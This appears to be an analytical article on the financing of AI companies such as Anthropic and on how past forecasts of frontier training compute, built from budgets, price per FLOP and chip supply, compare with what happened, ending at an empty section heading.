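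However, Anthropic's revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, according to Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth*. Epoch AI says it is natural to presume, before looking at the evidence, that leading AI companies can't keep tripling or quadrupling their revenue each year, and that growth will slow to a doubling and eventually to 20–30% a year. If Anthropic's revenue doubled each year while its compute spending tripled, that spending would exceed its revenue within about 16 months.

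Investors have been willing to cover such gaps. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 was the largest in history and, together with a $26 billion private share sale, brought in more than $107 billion, according to KRCU's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026). The founders received about $2 billion of that for their own shares. Anthropic already had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, and only $70 billion of its $895 billion in commitments falls due within a year.

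This money is partly tied to the chip market, because the buyers in the private sale included Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which also supply Anthropic with compute. Demand for shares can also fall quickly. The Nasdaq index of mostly technology companies had fallen by more than 11% since early October. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's heavy spending on compute had reduced demand for its shares.

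The cloud companies that build most of the data centres are also close to spending all the cash their operations bring in. Axios put their 2026 investment at nearly $700 billion. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, after which they would have to draw on savings or borrow.

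Lending against chips is the newest source of money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) gives the terms of the loan behind Anthropic's first gigawatt of leased TPUs. Anthropic's payments on the five-year lease repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the chips. They divided the loan into three parts with different risks:

| Part of the loan | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom covers losses |
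|---|---|---|---|
| A1, repaid before B | $6 billion | 1 point above US government bonds | Yes |
| A2, repaid before B | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B, repaid last | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

The higher interest rate raises the price of compute only slightly. On a five-year loan with equal yearly payments, borrowing at 8.5% instead of 5.75% raises each payment by less than 8%. Broadcom's guarantee matters more because it makes lenders willing to lend such a large sum.

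Similar loans pay for the buildings. Five project companies borrowed $15.2 billion for data centres with 1.43 GW of computing equipment. The operator Fluidstack will rent the data centres for Anthropic's use, and Google's guarantees cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. One of the loans still carries 7.75% interest, so the lenders evidently see some risk in the projects.

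Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. Lenders committed nearly $50 billion to a plan that Anthropic had announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year, and they arranged much of this financing before revenue surged. The record listing three months after the article appeared supports this conclusion.

But suppliers guaranteed 87% of the money for the TPUs, so the loans are weaker evidence of Anthropic's own credit than their size suggests. The investment firm Blackstone expects Anthropic's first credit rating to be BB+, just below the grade that many cautious lenders require. The conclusion also applies only to developers whose suppliers are willing to guarantee their debts. A smaller company might have to borrow at the unguaranteed rate or be unable to get a loan.

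Even Anthropic can't get chips sooner by borrowing. Its lenders are releasing the loan for its TPUs in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, with around $24 billion due for release by the summer of 2027. If the racks are late, the rest of the loan will be delayed too.

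## Forecasts from budgets and a falling price per FLOP

Most long-range forecasts of affordable training compute project the budget and FLOP per dollar separately, in five steps:

1. Pick today's FLOP per dollar.
2. Extend it along a trend.
3. Project the largest budget that anyone will commit to one training run.
4. Multiply the two.
5. Cap the budget, often at a share of gross domestic product (GDP).

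At the March 2026 rental price, a dollar buys 6.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. If FLOP per dollar grows 40% a year, a dollar buys 2.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in 2030. If the largest budget also doubles every year from $1 billion in 2026, it reaches $16 billion in 2030 and pays for about 3.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. With a cap of $300 billion, roughly 1% of US GDP, the budget reaches the cap in 2034, after about eight doublings. If the cap then rises with real GDP at 3% a year, compute grows about 44% a year instead of 180%.

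The method also works backwards. A forecaster can start from the growth in compute, divide it by the growth in FLOP per dollar to get the growth in cost, and work out when nobody could pay:

years until the ceiling = log(ceiling ÷ today's cost) ÷ log(yearly growth factor of cost)

The answer depends on the logarithm of the ceiling, so it changes slowly as the ceiling rises. If costs triple every year, a ceiling ten times as high adds only about two years.

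### How long the 2018 trend could last

OpenAI reported in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled roughly every 3.5 months for about six years, a 300,000-fold increase from the image classifier AlexNet to the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI thought absolute limits on spending were still far away, because the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computer hardware.

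*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) estimated that the cost of the largest project would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey assumed that compute would keep growing about tenfold a year while its price fell tenfold every 4 or 12 years, two rates he took from AI Impacts. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at $10 million including experiments, partly by guessing that Google's chips cost Google a tenth of what it charged the public.

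Carey took $20 billion as the most a company could spend on one project, because Amazon and Google each had a research budget of around that much a year. For the US government, he set the limit at $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, about what the Manhattan Project had cost at its peak. Companies would reach their limit in 3.7 to 4.6 years and the government in 4.9 to 6.0. If specialised hardware made computing another thousand times cheaper, the trend could last three or four years longer, or about ten years at most.

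In his footnotes, Carey used 0.97 as the number of tenfold increases in compute per year, but it was the number of years compute took to grow tenfold. With this error corrected, costs rise tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years, and each ceiling arrives three to six months sooner.

The trend ended long before it reached either ceiling. *On AI and Compute*, a 2019 reply to Carey, calculated that a project on the trend would cost about $700 million by late 2019. OpenAI's GPT-3, the best-known large model of 2020, probably cost less than $5 million to train. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 125 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, while the trend implied nearly 400,000 times as much.

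Carey had presented his dates as upper bounds, and they held. His price range also held up reasonably well. He estimated that the final AlphaGo Zero run cost about $3 million, and GPT-4 cost about $40 million by the amortised method. A 13-fold rise in cost for 125 times the compute implies that FLOP per dollar grew by roughly 50% a year, well within his range of 21% to 78%, although the $3 million is a guess. The assumption that spending would keep growing five- to eightfold a year proved wrong. The corporate ceiling now looks low. Anthropic alone was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute by the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, though that figure covers all its computing and not one project.

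Lohn and Musser asked the same question in 2022, assuming that compute doubled every 3.4 months, or grew 11.5-fold a year. They measured compute in petaFLOPS-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and priced one at $450 on Google's TPUs running at full speed. A model on the trend at the end of 2021 would have needed just over a million petaFLOPS-days and cost more than $450 million. By October 2022 the largest run would have cost as much as the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion fusion laboratory. By May 2023 it would have cost as much as the $13.25 billion search for the Higgs boson, and by October 2024 its cost as a share of GDP would have passed that of the Apollo programme in its peak year.

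They then varied the price and recorded when one run would cost more than the entire US GDP:

| Compute per dollar | Cost passes US GDP |
|---|---|
| No improvement | June 2026 |
| Doubles every four years | November 2026 |
| Doubles every two years | May 2027 |

The falling price makes so little difference because compute was doubling 3.5 times a year. A price that halves every two years offsets half a doubling a year, which slows the growth in cost by a seventh.

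Prices fell faster than in any of the three cases. At 40% utilisation, Lohn and Musser's price would be about $1,125 per petaFLOPS-day, and the one-year H100 contract price of March 2026 is about $142, despite a shortage. This implies that FLOP per dollar grew by about 60% a year, though part of that growth comes from comparing an advertised price with a negotiated one. Using 60% in their calculation would move the date only to around mid-2027.

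They were right that the trend could not last, and they expected it to break within two or three years. They noted that GPT-3 had already used less than a fifth of the compute the trend implied for its release date. At their price per FLOP, a training run costing all of US GDP would use about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, over a thousand times what the largest clusters of 2026 could perform in a few months.

But the slowdown was milder than Lohn and Musser's report suggested. They expected AI research to rely more on better algorithms and less on sheer computing power. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest training runs still grew by a factor of four to five a year. Developers could afford this because their budgets grew by a factor of two or three a year instead of ten.

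### Cotra's spending path

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" assumed much slower growth in spending over the long term. She wanted to know when developers could afford to train an AI system with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. She estimated how much compute such a system would need, based on the computation done by brains and by evolution, and compared that with how much the richest developer could buy.

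She assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, and that this amount would double every 2.5 years before levelling off near 10²⁴, the same limit as in *GATE*. She expected the cost of the largest training run to rise from a few million dollars in 2020 to $1 billion in 2025, and then to double about every two years, reaching the low hundreds of billions by 2040. She considered this possible because large technology companies each held around $100 billion in cash and could borrow more.

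Cotra capped spending on the final training run at 1% of the largest economy's GDP, growing by 3% a year. The Manhattan and Apollo projects suggested that a government might spend 0.75% of GDP a year for about four years. Cotra raised this to 1% for five years because transformative AI would be worth more. She also assumed that a whole project costs five times as much as its final run, so the final run could use a fifth of the five-year total, or 1% of one year's GDP.

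Multiplying her two inputs for 2025 gives 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the leading models trained in 2024, such as GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3, used about 3 × 10²⁶. Her forecast was close to that estimate, even though the largest published run was around 10²³ FLOP when she made it.

Cotra's forecast was accurate partly because she underestimated FLOP per dollar by a factor of two to three and overestimated the cost of the largest run by a similar factor, and these errors cancelled. Her price, in 2020 dollars, corresponds to about 3.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per 2025 dollar, while a customer with a one-year H100 contract got 8.5 × 10¹⁷ in October 2025. A run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s cost $360 million to $490 million, depending on whether the developer owned the chips or rented them at 2024 prices.

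Forecasters with good track records did worse on spending. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's assumptions with the forecasts of "superforecasters" in a tournament. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and they expected spending to double only every 8.4 years after that. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, had already cost more than $35 million.

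The slower growth that Cotra expected after 2025 has not yet appeared. Total compute spending at Anthropic and OpenAI was still growing three- to fourfold a year in late 2026, while her forecast for the largest run was 1.4-fold a year. The comparison is indirect, because developers could be putting a smaller share of their compute spending into final runs.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* also judges that Cotra's spending and price inputs were close. Her model still put transformative AI in the early 2050s, which many forecasters now consider late. The review attributes the late date to her estimate of algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. She assumed about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's later figures give about 200%. She also did not account for training runs getting longer.

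### Epoch AI's dollar thresholds

In Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), Ben Cottier estimated the hardware cost of the final training run for 124 AI systems published from 2009 to 2022, assuming 35% utilisation and a two-year hardware life. Costs across all the systems grew by a factor of 3.1 a year. For the 25 largest since late 2015, they grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.5.

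Cottier then asked when one run would cost $233 billion, or 1% of US GDP in 2021:

| Starting point | Growth in cost per year | Date (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| $3.27 million in 2022 | 3.1 times | 2032 (2031–2036) |
| $3.27 million in 2022 | 1.6 times | 2047 (2035–2071) |
| $200 million in 2025 | 2.0 times | 2036 (2032–2065) |
| $380 million in 2025 | 1.6 times | 2040 (2033–2062) |

The $3.27 million is his estimate for Google's Minerva, the most expensive model in the data. The third row is his own judgement, and the fourth is his final forecast, which gives weight to Cotra's argument that growth would slow.

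The final forecast's starting cost of $380 million for 2025 was a very good estimate, as the largest runs of 2024 cost between $360 million and $490 million. Extending the historical trend from Minerva would have given only about $60 million. The fitted trend for large systems was even less accurate, giving about $80 million for 2030, which developers had exceeded by 2024.

A year later, Cottier and colleagues found that costs were growing 2.4 times a year, so the earlier estimate of 1.6 was too low. Expensive early outliers such as AlphaGo Zero had flattened the earlier trend, as Cottier had suspected. If the largest run costs $1.1 billion at the start of 2027 and costs keep growing 2.4 times a year, one run would reach $233 billion in early 2033. If it costs $4.7 billion and costs keep growing 3.5 times a year, one run would reach that amount in early 2030. This range is close to the simple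 extrapolation and much earlier than the forecast Cottier preferred.

### When funding stops growing

*Slowdown After 2028* combines fast growth now with a ceiling a few years away. It compares three generations of training cluster:

| Year | Cluster | 16-bit peak, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s (GPT-4) | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 10²⁰ |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips in Abilene, Texas | 1.1 × 10²¹ |

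Speed grew by a factor of about 3.55 a year. The 2024 cluster cost $4–5 billion including the building, and the Abilene cluster, built for OpenAI, was expected to cost $22–28 billion. Costs therefore grew by a factor of about 2.35 a year, and speed per dollar by a factor of about 1.4.

At that pace, a leading cluster would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. The post describes the first figure as borderline plausible and the second as unlikely unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. Once funding stops growing, clusters get faster only as computing gets cheaper. Speed increases about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase, at 1.4 times a year, takes 22 years, until about 2050.

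Commenters questioned whether the price trend would stay at 1.4 times a year once money was tight. One expected most of Nvidia's profit margin to disappear by 2030, making data centres 30–60% cheaper. The reply was that a 60% saving happens only once and shortens the 22 years needed for a 2,000-fold increase by less than three. If the saving came before 2029, it would speed up growth before the slowdown and make the slowdown sharper. Another commenter thought that rising chip output and better chips would support growth of about 1.56 times a year, which would still take 17 years to deliver the same increase.

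By late 2026 the fast-growth half of the forecast was on track. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3 times a year. The hoped-for fall in Nvidia's margin had not happened.

The funding limit looks less certain than it did in 2025. After Anthropic's rapid revenue growth and record stock-market listing, $140 billion for a cluster in 2028 no longer seems extreme. The $770 billion cluster still does, because it would cost more than the largest cloud companies planned to invest in all their data centres in 2026. The argument for a limit therefore still holds, but when spending reaches it depends on revenue growth, which nobody forecast well. A delay of a year or two would not change the shape of the curve.

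### Billion-dollar and ten-billion-dollar runs

In 2024, Dario Amodei said that models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and that he expected training runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026.

Based on the compute estimate for GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, the largest training runs of 2024 cost less than $500 million. The chips, servers and buildings cost $4–5 billion. Amodei's figure of $1 billion would be about right if it included experiments and staff.

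A forecast of $10 billion for one training run by 2026 looks too high. Anthropic spent less than that on all its compute in the first half of the year. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion over the whole year. If half went to research and a tenth of that half to final training runs, as in earlier years, all its final runs would cost $2.5 billion in total.

The size of the clusters also suggests that training runs cost less than the forecast $10 billion. *Slowdown After 2028* calculates that the Abilene site could train a model with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would cost $2 billion to $3 billion at SemiAnalysis's estimates of what Blackwell chips cost their owners. No developer has published the cost of a 2026 run, so a more expensive one is possible. But the $10 billion forecast holds only for the purchase price of a cluster, which had already passed that level.

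### Which inputs matter most

The forecasts differ much more in their spending assumptions than in their price assumptions. The table converts both to yearly growth.

| Forecast | Growth in FLOP per dollar | Growth in spending |
|---|---|---|
| Carey | 21–78% | 5.2–7.7 times |
| Lohn and Musser | 0–41% | 8.1–11.5 times |
| Cotra, after 2025 | 32% | 1.4 times |
| Epoch AI, 2023, final forecast | Not used separately | 1.6 times |
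| *Slowdown After 2028*, before the slowdown | 40% | 2.35 times |

Estimates of actual growth in spending on the largest runs range from 2.4 to 3.5 times a year. The forecasts that extended the 2018 compute trend were far above this range, and those that expected an early slowdown were below it. Most of the price assumptions overlap with the 30–49% that later studies found, and none was wrong enough to change a conclusion.

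A small calculation shows why. It gives the increase in affordable compute after five years:

| | Spending doubles every year | Spending triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar grows 30% a year | 119-fold | 902-fold |
| FLOP per dollar grows 49% a year | 235-fold | 1,785-fold |

Assuming the faster price decline instead of the slower one doubles the forecast, while assuming the higher spending growth rate instead of the lower one multiplies it by 7.6. The two price trends cover most of the disagreement among recent hardware studies, but the evidence on spending allows a wider range than growth of two to three times a year. A forecaster with limited time should therefore focus mainly on budgets.

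The order reverses once spending reaches its ceiling. With a fixed budget, 30% annual growth in compute per dollar gives 14 times the compute after ten years, and 49% gives 54 times. Forecasts for the 2040s, such as Cotra's, therefore depend heavily on the price trend, which affects forecasts for 2030 only modestly.

Using a single value for each input also hides the uncertainty in a forecast. Astral Codex Ten cites Marius Hobbhahn's criticism that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used fixed numbers instead of ranges for quantities such as how long the price takes to halve. Epoch AI's later version of the method, which projects the training compute of future models, uses conservative, median and aggressive scenarios for investment and other inputs.

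### Chips at the trend price

These calculations all assume that a developer with the money can buy chips at the trend price. A shortage breaks this assumption even when the long-run trend is right. If FLOP per dollar grows 49% a year for three years and not at all for two, it rises 3.3-fold over the five years, less than the 3.7-fold rise from steady growth of 30% a year.

The method also treats budget and price as independent, although large budgets push prices up when supply is slow to respond. Suppose all buyers triple their total spending in a year while manufacturers can supply only 2.5 times as much computing power, the recent rate of growth. The average dollar then buys 17% less computing power. The budget method with a 49% trend would predict 4.5 times as much computing power, almost twice what manufacturers could supply.

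In 2019, a commenter on *On AI and Compute* suggested that if a new use for processors attracted enough money, manufacturers would build more chip factories, and experience might even keep the price from rising. That is reasonable for the long run, but a new factory takes two to four years to build, and the budgets in these forecasts can grow tenfold or more in that time.

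## Forecasts that add limits on chip supply

A budget forecast can call for more chips than manufacturers will make. The supply method therefore starts with the chips. A forecaster projects how many AI chips the industry will produce and how fast they will be, then estimates how much of that computing power one developer could put into one training run:

largest run = world stock of chips × developer's share × part used for the run × speed per chip × utilisation × length of run

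Forecasters usually count the stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total speed. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world total had passed 15 million by January 2026. A developer with 10% of that stock who used 40% of its chips for one run would have 600,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, these chips would perform about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days.

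The developer also has to pay for the run, so the forecast is the smaller of the chip-supply result and the budget result. At the March 2026 rental price, 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP costs about $3.4 billion. Chip supply would therefore limit a developer with $10 billion but not one with $1 billion, whose budget would run out first.

### Epoch AI's ceilings for 2030

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year, which would take the largest run to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. It estimated four ceilings separately:

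| Limit | Largest run in 2030, FLOP |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ (central estimate 9 × 10²⁹) |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delays between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Taking all four together, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible. It expected power to become the limit first, followed by chips.

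To estimate the limit set by chip supply, Epoch AI assumed that AI chip production would grow by 30% to 100% a year, in line with plans for advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and that new chips would get 44% faster each year. Together, these rates imply that the computing power sold grows by a factor of 1.9 to 2.9 a year. The later measurement of 2.5 falls within that range.

Epoch AI based the developer's share of chips on Google, which probably had the largest stock at the start of 2024, with 0.4 to 1.4 million of the world's 1.5 to 3.5 million H100-equivalents. It reasoned that serving last year's model takes about as much compute as training it did, and that training the next one takes four times as much, so it assumed that four-fifths of a developer's chips would be available for training. It therefore estimated that one run could use 26% of the world's chips (range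 16% to 40%) for two to nine months.

Supply has kept up with this forecast so far. Under the central estimate, a single run would use 100 million H100-equivalents, which would require a worldwide stock of about 385 million. The stock was 15 million in January 2026, so it would have to grow 2.3-fold a year to reach that level by the start of 2030.

The 26% share looks too high because it counts all of Google's chips, including those its AI laboratory didn't use. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI used more computing power than any other laboratory at the end of 2025, but that its 1.7 million H100-equivalents were only about 12% of the world total. About half of OpenAI's computing power went to research. Replacing the original assumptions with 12% and one-half lowers the chip ceiling from 9 × 10²⁹ to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, just enough for the fourfold trend.

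Budgets could limit training compute at about the same level as chip supply. If spending in the earlier budget example tripled every year instead of doubling, it would pay for 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. If it doubled, it would pay for a fifth of that, and chip supply would not be the limit.

Epoch AI's ranking of the limits has held up less well than its totals. Epoch AI projected that US data centres would have about 30 gigawatts of capacity for AI by 2030, with about 10 gigawatts going to the largest company. But its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts as early as 2027.

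Wafers became scarce much sooner than Epoch AI expected. In 2024 it calculated that two million H100s would use only about 5% of TSMC's 5-nanometre capacity, and the wafer limit in its model had little effect before 2030. That limit combined all of TSMC's advanced processes, so it did not capture a shortage concentrated in the 3-nanometre process.

The range around the chip ceiling may also be too wide. Epoch AI reasoned that developers would train for longer if chip production grew slowly, but its published inputs use a positive correlation of 0.5 between training length and growth in chip production. This makes long runs more likely when chips are plentiful, which widens the range at both ends.

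### The forecast behind *AI 2027*

Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) contains the supply projections for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. Dean expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow about 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. Each year, chips would do 1.35 times as much work for their size, and manufacturers would make 1.65 times as many. For the second figure, Dean assumed that packaging and HBM capacity would double every year, but that newer chips would be harder to make, which would offset part of the gain.

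The forecast then applies the supply method to a fictional leading company. The table shows its first three models:

| Training period | World stock, H100-equivalents | Company's share | Part used for training | Training compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 – May 2025 | 10 million | 6% | 40% | 10²⁷ |
| July 2025 – February 2026 | 18 million | 9% | 40% | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| April 2026 – March 2027 | 38 million | 14% | 36% | 2 × 10²⁸ |

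In the second row, for example, the company runs about 650,000 H100-equivalents at 30% utilisation for eight months, for a total of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Most of Dean's inputs have been close. Dean forecast a chip stock of 18 million for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI counted a little over 15 million. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, about 9 million of that 15 million were sold in 2025, and the stock would reach 94 million by the end of 2027. OpenAI's 12% share was ahead of the forecast, and it plans to spend about $50 billion in 2026, compared with the $40 billion Dean forecast for the leading company.

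The share of compute used for training is the weakest input. OpenAI's final training runs took less than 10% of its research compute spending in 2024, whereas Dean assigned 40% of the company's total compute to training. Dean's figure also covers training that never led to a release, so the gap is smaller than it looks, but nearly all of that 40% goes to one model in the table. If a single model got 10% of the company's compute, the run ending in March 2027 would use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁸.

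Dean expected wafer supply to become a limit only after 2027, when it would slow the growth in chip numbers from 65% to 25% a year. Chips would still improve 1.35-fold a year, so the computing power produced would grow about 1.7-fold a year. The wafer shortage began earlier than Dean expected, but AI companies could still take capacity from phones and PCs, which has postponed the slowdown.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* builds on Dean's work but is more pessimistic. It puts growth in the world's AI compute at about 2.2-fold a year, down from 3.4-fold, and projects only 1.25-fold by 2031. The main reason is a shortage of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on a wafer.

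### CNAS's cost and hardware limits

CNAS's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) also projects compute under "hardware limits", by which it means that chips stop improving, not that they run short. The projection starts from GPT-4, which used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost $50 million in 2022. On the existing trend, compute doubles every 7 months and price-performance every 25 months, so costs double every 9.7 months.

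CNAS then assumed that both trends would slow. In its forecast, the doubling time for costs gets 1.5 months longer every year, and price-performance starts to level off in 2027 and stops improving by 2035, as transistors approach the size of a silicon atom.

| | 2024 | 2027 | 2030 | 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, existing trend | $280 million | $3.6 billion | $50 billion | $600 billion |
| Compute, existing trend | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 8.0 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 × 10²⁹ | 1.0 × 10³¹ |
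| Cost, with limits | $220 million | $1.2 billion | $4.3 billion | $12 billion |
| Compute, with limits | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.9 × 10²⁸ | 8.1 × 10²⁸ |

The limits reduce forecast compute in 2030 by a factor of 15, nearly all of it because spending is 12 times lower. CNAS describes the slowdown in spending in its forecast as arbitrary, and the slowdown starts too early. The largest training runs of 2024 used more compute and cost more than on either forecast path.

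The report mentions the number of available chips as a possible limit but doesn't model it. It is a budget forecast with slower growth, and its 2030 figure doesn't account for whether a developer could get enough chips.

### Longer projects, slower growth

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that compute would grow more slowly even if investors had enough money. Nobody knows how much a much larger model will earn, so investors prefer to pay for one expansion, see what it brings in, and then decide on the next. Each expansion also takes longer than the one before, because it needs things that take longer to build:

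| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Its own GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

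On these estimates, lead times grow by about a year for every tenfold increase in compute. OpenAI had compute worth more than $15 billion, growing 2.2-fold a year. That growth would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay it until about 2035.

The delay reaches five years because investors wait at every round of investment, although the lead time itself grows by less than two years as investment rises from $15 billion to $1 trillion. If each round is 2.2 times the last, each lead time is about four months longer than the one before. Over five rounds the extra waits are 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 months, or five years in total. This estimate is sensitive to how much the lead time grows with each tenfold increase in investment, which the article gives as a year in one place and eight months in another. Epoch AI thought four months was possible,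 which would make the total delay less than two years.

Lead times can also shrink. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days. Developers can apply for permits before they have the money, and a government could pay to speed up construction.

The slowdown in investment had not appeared by late 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic were increasing their compute spending faster than the 2.2-fold growth in the article. Lenders and suppliers had also committed money years ahead, before they could see the returns on earlier projects. If financiers don't wait for results, longer lead times delay each project, but the delays don't accumulate from one project to the next.

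Chip factories became a constraint earlier than the table suggests. The table matches each constraint to one laboratory's investment, but all the laboratories depend on the same factories. TSMC ran out of clean-room space when the largest laboratories were each spending tens of billions of dollars a year.

### Scarcity as a cost in *GATE*

*GATE*, Epoch AI's economic model, calculates how much investment in compute would be worthwhile. To maximise the value of consumption over time, an imaginary planner divides the world's output among consumption, computing equipment, other capital and research, which improves the chips. Adjustment costs make it more expensive to expand computing quickly.

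According to Epoch AI's lead-time article, the optimal investment in AI today under the model is $25 trillion, a result the article calls dubious. That is about 35 times what the largest cloud companies planned to invest in 2026. The sum is so large partly because the potential reward is large. Workers around the world earn about $60 trillion a year, and the model's planner knows in advance how much of their work AI will be able to do.

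*GATE* has an optional setting in which the planner is uncertain about this and learns from results, which reduces investment. With or without that setting, the planner can expand faster by paying more, but a real buyer in 2026 could not pay TSMC to open a new factory the same year. *GATE* is therefore more useful for estimating how much investors might want to spend than for estimating how many chips they could get.

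### A year of shortage, worked through

The earlier example, in which spending triples and supply grows 2.5-fold, can illustrate how a shortage affects one developer's training budget, which none of these forecasts shows directly. Suppose the developer spends $1 billion this year at the March 2026 rental price, which buys 6.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and keeps the same share of the supply next year. If the trend held, FLOP per dollar would rise 1.49-fold.

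| | Budget method | Supply method |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Growth in compute | 4.5-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Compute bought | 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Change in price per FLOP | 33% lower | 20% higher |

The developer gets the smaller amount. It pays three times as much for 2.5 times the compute, so the price per FLOP rises by 20% (3 ÷ 2.5 = 1.2). On the trend, compute would have grown 2.5-fold in just over seven months, so after a year the developer is almost five months behind. After a second year like this, it would be about nine months behind and paying 44% more per FLOP than at the start.

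The example assumes that all other buyers also triple their spending, so the developer's share doesn't change. The developer trains only on newly supplied chips, uses the same fraction of its compute for the run, and trains for the same length of time. Suppliers can't add capacity during the year.

It also assumes that sellers raise prices until buyers have spent all their money. If sellers instead kept prices on their falling trend and rationed chips, as TSMC partly does with wafers, the developer would spend about $1.7 billion and have $1.3 billion left over. It would still get 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, because the shortage limits compute by the same amount whether or not prices rise.

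### How one developer can stay on trend

To keep up with the budget forecast, the developer needs 1.79 times as much compute as its fixed share provides (4.47 ÷ 2.5) in the first year of shortage. That ratio is multiplied by 1.79 again in each further year. The table shows four ways to get the extra compute, using roughly realistic starting points for a leading laboratory.

| Change | First year | How long it works |
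|---|---|---|
| Larger share of world supply | From 10% to 18% | 2.4 years, up to a 40% share |
| Longer training run | From 4 months to 7 | 1.4 years, up to 9 months |
| Compute moved from serving users to research | Research rises from 50% to 89% of the total | 1.2 years, until no users are left |
| Research compute moved from experiments to the final run | From 10% to 18% | 2.8 years, up to 50% |

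A developer can combine these changes. Their effects multiply, so the time gained from each adds up, and the developer could stay on trend for more than six years even without taking compute from its users. To do so, it would have to outbid its competitors and give up nearly half of its experiments. These options explain why a chip shortage need not reduce the size of the largest training run for some time. For the same reason, Epoch AI expected training compute to keep growing fivefold a year for one or two years after growth in a laboratory's total compute slowed.

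Older chips help less. If sales have grown 2.5-fold a year for some time, so has the stock of working chips, and counting the older ones doesn't change the growth rate. They do soften a sudden slowdown in sales. With 15 million H100-equivalents in use, 9 million of them sold in the past year, the stock would still grow by 60% over the next year if sales stayed flat.

Relying on old chips for a long time is expensive. CNAS estimated that by 2027, developers limited to the chips that US export rules allow in China could pay about ten times as much for training as developers using the newest chips.

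### Why all developers can't do the same

One developer can raise its share of the world's chips only if someone else's falls. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 41% of the total. If all five needed their share to grow by a factor of 1.79 each year, they would use 73% of the world's supply after one year and all of it after about 18 months, leaving none for other companies, universities and governments. If all the buyers offered more money, they would only drive up the price.

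The leading laboratories have been increasing their shares of the world's computing power. Epoch AI expected the computing power of OpenAI and Anthropic to grow about fourfold in 2026. If the world total grew 2.5-fold that year, the two companies' combined share would rise from about 20% to 31%.

Even before the latest shortage, forecasts that training compute would keep growing at its past rate assumed that the leading developers could keep taking a larger share of the world's AI chips or training for longer. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* finds that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, while the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year.

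### A delay or a lasting change

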